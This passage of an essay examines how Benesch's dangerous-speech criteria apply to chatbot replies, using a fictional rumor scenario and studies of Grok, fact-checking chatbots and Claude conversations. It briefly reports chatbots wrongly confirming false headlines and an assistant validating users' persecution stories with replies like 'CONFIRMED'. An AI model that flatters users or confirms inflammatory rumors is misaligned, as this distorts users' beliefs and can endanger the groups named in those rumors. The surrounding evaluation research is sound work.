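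Outputs that quote or criticize dangerous speech can overwhelm an evaluator with false flags, because people discuss such speech much more often than chatbots produce it. Suppose that a million outputs include 1,000 dangerous ones and 20,000 that quote or criticize dangerous speech. An evaluator that catches 90 percent of the 1,000 and wrongly flags 10 percent of the 20,000 will produce 900 correct flags and 2,000 false ones. If the provider blocked every flagged output, most of the blocked outputs would be useful to somebody.

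Exempting everything that looks like history or scholarship would also exempt racism disguised as academic discourse, which the Council of Europe's toolkit for analysing hate speech warns evaluators about. Such racism uses obscure or discredited theories as sources. A user can also cut a slogan out of a careful history lesson and post it alone, and the label on the original reply would not apply to that post.

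For violence prevention, missing a warning sign is a more serious error than raising a false alarm. In 2008, Kenyan radio broadcasts encouraged members of the Kalenjin ethnic group to "clear the weeds", meaning the rival Kikuyu. A judge would miss this meaning unless it was familiar with the code, and it would still have to distinguish coded uses of the phrase from literal ones.

According to the Dangerous Speech Project, dangerous speech is easiest to identify just before an outbreak of violence, because by then it often calls for violence or endorses it. Months or years earlier, the language tends to be ambiguous and coded. A label that requires a call to violence therefore works less well early on, when there is more time to prevent violence.

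Fearful messages that don't use coded language are also easy to miss. Verma and colleagues searched for posts containing words from a list made up largely of slurs, and they treated violence-provoking speech as a subset of hateful speech. They acknowledge that their search missed posts that referred to Asians only as "they" or "them". A classifier trained on such data would have few examples of a worried person calmly warning the neighbors.

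An evaluator can catch more of these messages by flagging any claim that a group poses a threat. But this would also flag accurate news about armed groups, including warnings that people need in order to escape, so the evaluator should review flagged outputs more closely rather than block them automatically.

### What an evaluator can know when the text appears

When a chatbot finishes a reply, the provider has the text, the prompt and the earlier turns of the conversation. It usually knows the language and may know the country. *MTMCS-Bench*, by Liu, Kim and colleagues, points out that most tests of context-dependent safety cover only a single turn and often miss malicious intent that emerges gradually. A judge can avoid some of this problem by reading the whole conversation, which an outside evaluator with only a screenshot can't do.

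A full assessment requires much more, as the Council of Europe's toolkit shows. It turns the six factors of the Rabat test into questions with graded answers. For example, an evaluator rates the speaker's credibility with the audience on a four-point scale and records the worst kind of abuse the target group has suffered in recent years, from verbal violence to murder. An evaluator can answer some of the questions before a chatbot writes anything, by looking up past attacks on a minority and its representation in politics. Others, such as how often the speaker repeats a message and how many people it reaches, can be answered only afterward, if at all. According to the toolkit, audience size is very hard to estimate.

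Sorted by Benesch's five elements, the information looks roughly like this:

| Element | Available when the text appears | Available later, if at all |
|---|---|---|
| Message | The reply, the prompt and earlier turns | How readers understood it, and whether anyone cut or altered it |
| Audience | Language, perhaps country, and what the user has disclosed | What the user really believed, and who else read it |
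| Context | Past violence, laws and known disputes | A rumor or attack the following day |
| Speaker | The persona and the provider | How much this reader trusts them, and who reposts the reply |
| Medium | Whether the reply is private or public | Reposts, and how many other users got the same claim |

Derczynski and colleagues distinguish between a hazard, which is a possible source of harm, and a risk, which combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. Bleach is a hazard even in a locked cupboard, but the risk depends on who can open it. They add that some outputs become harmful only in a particular setting or when people use them more than once. A label attached when an output is generated can identify a hazard reasonably well, but it can support only a provisional estimate of whether the output is dangerous speech, because that is a judgment about risk.

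A judge would be more useful if it recorded what it can see in the text instead of choosing between "safe" and "unsafe". For the sentence about weapons across the river, it could note that the text accuses an identifiable group of preparing for violence, offers no evidence and calls for no action. It could add that the rating would rise if the groups had fought recently or if someone posted the reply publicly. A person who knows the area could then review the cases where those conditions hold.

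Such a record would also let the provider revise its ratings. If someone burned down a shop in the district a week later, the provider could find every recent reply that had accused the shopkeeper's group of arming itself and have local experts rate those replies again. It couldn't find them if it had stored only the label "safe".

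## How would the original and revised criteria judge the same message in four settings?

A judge model that is given only the text would label a rumor the same way wherever it appeared, but an analyst using Benesch's framework also has to consider the setting. A good way to test how well the framework's five elements apply to chatbots is to keep the rumor fixed and change how people come across it.

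Suppose two groups, the easterners and the westerners, live on either side of a market town. They have fought twice in a month, and people on both sides have died. A false rumor then spreads among the easterners that the westerners are about to attack. The rumor contains no insults and doesn't urge anyone to act.

The town is fictional, but the situation is realistic. In 2012 and 2013, a series of massacres took place between the Orma and the Pokomo, two ethnic groups in Kenya's Tana Delta. The Sentinel Project (2015), which works to prevent genocide, sent a team to find out why and concluded that rumors had been a major cause. Many of the rumors were false, and some people seemed to be spreading them maliciously.

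In the invented town, the rumor reaches people in four ways:

- A respected elder repeats it on the only local radio station.
- A frightened easterner privately asks a chatbot whether the westerners are about to attack, and it answers that they are.
- Someone posts the rumor on a social platform, another user tags a chatbot's public account to ask whether it is true, and the account replies that it is.
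- Five hundred easterners each ask a chatbot to write a warning about the attack, and each posts a differently worded version under their own name.

### The original five elements

In the table, "high" means the element makes the rumor much more dangerous. "No answer" means the framework offers no good way to rate the element, and "misleading" means the framework's usual questions lead to a rating that is probably wrong.

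| Element | Elder on the radio | Private answer | Public reply | Five hundred posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | High | High | High | High, but with no rule for counting versions |
| Audience | High | High, if the fear is real | No answer | High |
| Context | High | High | High for local readers | High |
| Speaker | High | No answer | Misleading | Misleading |
| Medium | High | Misleading | Misleading | Misleading |

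The message rates high in all four settings because a prediction of attack makes striking first look like self-defense. *Defusing Hate*, Brown's guide to countering dangerous speech, uses almost the same rumor as an example of speech that can be dangerous even if nobody intends violence. The rumor's falsity doesn't affect the rating. According to the Dangerous Speech Project, such messages can be equally effective whether they are accurate, false or exaggerated. The analyst can rate each version in the five hundred posts but has no rule for deciding whether they are one message or many.

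The recent deaths are the relevant context. They make the rumor more inflammatory for anyone with ties to the town, but a stranger on another continent who reads the public reply may not know the groups exist.

The elder's listeners are local and afraid, and so are most friends of the five hundred posters. The private user's question suggests fear, although a journalist could have typed the same words. The public reply is harder to judge because the analyst can't tell who will read the thread. Judging it by its most susceptible reader doesn't help much, since almost any public post could reach somebody ready to believe it.

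The elder is the kind of speaker Benesch had in mind. The chatbot that answers in private has no office or family ties, and a first-time user may believe it without feeling close to it. The public account is famous, so an analyst could easily overrate its authority on a dispute in a small town. An analyst is likely to underrate the five hundred posters because they look like ordinary people with little influence, but a neighbor who sees six of their warnings may take them for independent reports.

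The radio station reaches most homes and has no local competitor. The private answer reaches one person, which suggests a very low rating, but other frightened people may be asking the same question that night. Anyone on the platform can read the public reply, but perhaps hardly anyone does. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied 169,137 exchanges with Grok on X between March and May 2025. The median reply had 44 impressions and no likes, replies or reposts. Most replies sit deep in existing threads, where casual readers don't see them. A few replies could still have had huge audiences, and the data cover only Grok's first three months of answering on X. Rating the five hundred posts one at a time would miss their combined reach, but adding up their followers would count many of the same neighbors repeatedly.

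All four versions can still count as dangerous speech, because inflammatory content and a susceptible audience are the only elements the framework always requires. Ranking them by danger is harder. An analyst who applied the usual questions mechanically would probably put the broadcast first, the public reply second, the posts third and the private answer last, but only the broadcast's position is reliable.

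### Assessing systems in use

AI researchers have faced a similar problem with misinformation. In 2023, most safety tests examined what a model could produce. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) argued that such tests are necessary but can't establish whether a system is safe. They drew on the idea from safety engineering that harm in a complex system often comes from how its parts and users interact, even if no part has failed.

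They proposed three layers of evaluation. The capability layer covers the system itself, including how often it gives false information. The human interaction layer covers the people who use it and whether they believe what they read. The systemic impact layer covers the society around them, including whether it has institutions that people trust to check facts. Evaluators can work on all three layers at once. Some effects are too small to detect in individual users but become important across a population.

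The idea has spread faster than evaluators have put it into practice. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that by December 2023 fewer than 6 percent of evaluations of generative AI had accounted for how people interact with it. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) calls for people with different perspectives to take part in debates about what a concept means. In the market town, that would mean asking both easterners and westerners what counts as confirming the rumor. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) goes further and proposes judging a system by how it changes people's abilities over time. For example, an evaluator could check whether someone who has asked a chatbot about three rumors is better at judging a fourth.

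These approaches suggest five additional questions about a machine's output. The list is this reference's proposal, and Benesch has not endorsed it:

1. Whose authority does the audience attach to the text?
2. How often does the system produce such text, and for whom?
3. What did the user ask for?
4. Who is likely to pass it on?
5. Who can change the output?

An analyst would still examine the message and the context. The first four questions split the speaker, audience and medium elements into things an evaluator can find out about a chatbot. The fifth is for deciding what to do and shouldn't affect the danger rating.

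| Question | Elder on the radio | Private answer | Public reply | Five hundred posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose authority? | The elder's and the station's | The chatbot's | The account's, and perhaps its owner's | Each poster's |
| How often, and for whom? | At each broadcast, for all listeners | Unknown without tests or logs | Countable, since the replies are public | At least 500 times, for people who wanted a warning |
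| What did the user ask for? | Nobody asked | Whether the rumor was true | A check, or help in an argument | A text to publish |
| Who will pass it on? | Listeners | The user, perhaps to family | Usually nobody | The posters' friends |
| Who can change it? | The elder or the station | The provider | The provider or the platform | Each poster for one text, the provider for later ones |

### What changes

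The original and revised criteria lead to nearly the same judgment of the elder's broadcast. This is reassuring, because a revision that changed that judgment would probably be a mistake.

The private answer changes the most. An analyst can now find evidence about its authority. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 Americans rated their trust in political headlines on a five-point scale, questioned a fact-checking chatbot about them, and rated them again. When the chatbot wrongly said that a false headline was true, trust in it rose by 0.45 points in one experiment and 0.27 in the other. The chatbots had a deliberate liberal or conservative slant, but for false headlines it made no difference how far participants thought the chatbot's politics were from their own. Nobody in these experiments feared an attack that night, so the effect on the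 frightened easterner could be much larger or smaller.

The provider should next establish whether the answer was a rare exception. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) shows that a provider can study this in real use. The paper analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found severe potential to distort a user's view of reality in fewer than one in a thousand. In some of these, the assistant had validated elaborate stories of persecution, with replies such as "CONFIRMED". About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, and the potential for harm generally rose with vulnerability. The provider should therefore look at how often local people asking about the clashes receive such answers. Outsiders can estimate this rate by repeated testing.

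The user reasonably asked whether the rumor was true, and refusing to answer would leave her with only the rumor. In He and colleagues' experiments, trust in false headlines also fell when the chatbot called them unverifiable, by 0.49 and 0.66 points on average, so the model would probably help by admitting that it doesn't know.

She may well tell other people what she learned. In a survey of more than 1,800 people in South Sudan, 41.4 percent admitted to spreading unverified rumors about conflict (Humanitarian Grand Challenge, 2025). If she repeats the answer to her brothers, she becomes a second speaker, and they may trust her more than they would trust any chatbot.

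Only the provider can change the reply that the next frightened person reads. Dukić and colleagues tested ten chatbots and concluded that a system's design affected risk more than the theme or tone of the prompts did, although one far-right chatbot accounts for much of that result. They also found that high-risk replies reinforced harmful narratives more often than they directly incited violence. The private answer likewise reinforces a harmful narrative without directly inciting violence.

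The public reply usually becomes less urgent. Its authority depends heavily on the account that posts it, because readers often have nothing else to check. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 requests for Grok to verify posts in January and February 2026. Only 30.4 percent of the answers they analyzed named or linked to a source, while 59.8 percent referred vaguely to reports or searches. Readers also rarely saw a competing correction from Community Notes, which let X users attach corrections to posts. In the final sample, 84.4 percent of posts never received a note and only 3.3 percent had one on display.

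Some people who tag the account don't want an answer. Wack and Warren used a language model to classify the requests, and it labeled about a quarter as rhetorical or as containing no question. Somebody who tags a chatbot to mock an opponent is unlikely to take up a weapon because of its reply. But an analyst should watch for a local figure who shares a screenshot, since that would return the rumor to something like the radio setting.

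The public account is also an awkward place to correct a rumor, because a public reply may introduce it to people who had never heard it. After the Tana Delta massacres, the Sentinel Project set up a service called Una Hakika to check rumors. According to The Communication Initiative, it sends its findings only to subscribers in the villages that reported a rumor, to avoid spreading the rumor further. A chatbot that answers one worried person in private automatically limits its correction to the person who asked. The private setting may therefore be the best one for correcting a rumor, even though it is hard for outsiders to monitor.

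The platform can at least act before a public reply appears. After Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, Good Morning America reported that X had announced it had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". But a hate-speech filter could easily miss this rumor.

With the new questions, the five hundred posts look like one serious event. The warnings carry the authority of the posters, whose friends don't know that a model wrote them. The users had asked for something to publish, so the provider could have known that each reply would probably reach more than one person. The provider can change later warnings, but it can't retract the posts.

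Five hundred generated corrections would probably be a poor substitute for human ones. In Tech Policy Press' *Can AI Rescue Democracy?*, members of the Dangerous Speech Project explain that people who see others object to hateful speech often feel safe enough to join in. They argue that AI-generated messages can't offer the same solidarity. Human organizers have also reached large numbers of people. Brown describes how Sisi ni Amani Kenya combined text messages with in-person work during the 2013 election cycle, reaching 65,000 subscribers in more than 20 communities.

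The broadcast still ranks first after these changes, and the posts probably rank second. The public reply usually drops to last. The private answer can't be ranked until somebody measures how often the chatbot gives it. It hardly matters as a single error, but if most frightened easterners who ask get the same answer, it could be nearly as dangerous as the broadcast.

### Is this just product-risk assessment?

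Safety engineers already ask how often a product fails, who uses it and who can fix it, and they don't need a theory of persuasion to do so. If a chatbot's false warnings are simply defects, like faulty brakes, the revised questions may have turned a theory of speech into ordinary product testing.

This fairly describes two of the five questions, the ones about frequency and about who can change the output, but borrowing them isn't a weakness. Weidinger and Raji's group draw on the history of medicines and cars to argue that testing before release must be followed by monitoring. For example, a US database of adverse events after vaccination helped reveal heart inflammation in people who had received a COVID-19 vaccine. That led to a warning and a change in the recommended dosage for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected.

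But such a reporting system depends on somebody noticing an injury. An easterner who wrongly believes that an attack is coming doesn't feel injured by the chatbot and may be grateful for the warning. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to interactions with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, judgments or actions. So complaints and satisfaction scores could make the most dangerous answers look like the best ones.

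The people in most danger are also outside the app's user base, since westerners who have never opened it will die if the easterners attack. Product safety can cover people other than users, and in Europe crashworthiness now includes protecting pedestrians and cyclists. But unlike a car, which can injure a pedestrian whatever its driver believes, the chatbot's answer endangers westerners only if easterners believe it and conclude that violence is justified. An evaluator needs Benesch's questions about fear, history and trust to judge how likely that is.

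An analyst can check whether the revised criteria still account for this by imagining that the chatbot gives the same private answer to a student in a distant city who has no connection with either group. The error is the same, so the number of defects wouldn't change, but the danger rating should fall almost to zero. If the rating stays the same, the analyst is no longer assessing dangerous speech.

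### Would wider criteria invite censorship?

Benesch's project holds that efforts against dangerous speech must never infringe on freedom of speech, partly because people who can't express grievances peacefully may find violence more attractive. The revised questions create two risks to that freedom. Asking who is likely to pass a message on could become an excuse to spy on private conversations, and asking who can change the output identifies whom a government could pressure. A minister who wanted to hide the clashes could tell a single company to stop its chatbot from discussing them, and Westerners could then no longer ask the chatbot whether it was safe to go to market.

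Free-speech advocates already see a trend in this direction. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt (2024) complain that people seem to have accepted total bans on "disinformation" and "hate speech" in generative AI without much debate. A determined government can misuse any set of criteria, but a real drawback of the revision is that criteria covering more speech give it more opportunities to do so.

Providers and analysts can reduce this drawback by keeping a danger rating separate from any decision to remove text. They can learn who passes rumors on by surveying people, as the researchers in South Sudan did, rather than following named users. They can measure how often a chatbot confirms a rumor by running tests or by using privacy-preserving tools that summarize patterns across many conversations, like the one Sharma and colleagues used.

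Suppression can also backfire. The Dangerous Speech Project's guide describes how a hate group tried to put anti-Muslim signs on buses and trains in several American cities in 2010. In Detroit, where the signs never appeared, public attention turned to their author as a victim of censorship. In New York, where they did appear, residents spoke out against them and made signs defending Muslims. The guide also describes a less intrusive measure that WhatsApp took after the lynchings in India, which was to limit how many chats a user could forward a message to, whatever its content.

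For the private answer, the provider could have the chatbot explain that it can't confirm the rumor, which removes nothing from the conversation. Even this could do harm, because the warning might be true. In one of two experiments by He and colleagues, calling a true headline unverifiable lowered trust in it by 0.63 points, though in the other trust rose slightly. If the westerners really were coming, an easterner might stay home because a chatbot had expressed doubt. A chatbot can reply in seconds but has no one nearby to ask, so it should also tell her who in the area could find out. Humanitarian Grand Challenge reports that local moderators in Yambio, South Sudan, check rumors with sources they trust and send back either reassurance or a warning within 24 hours.
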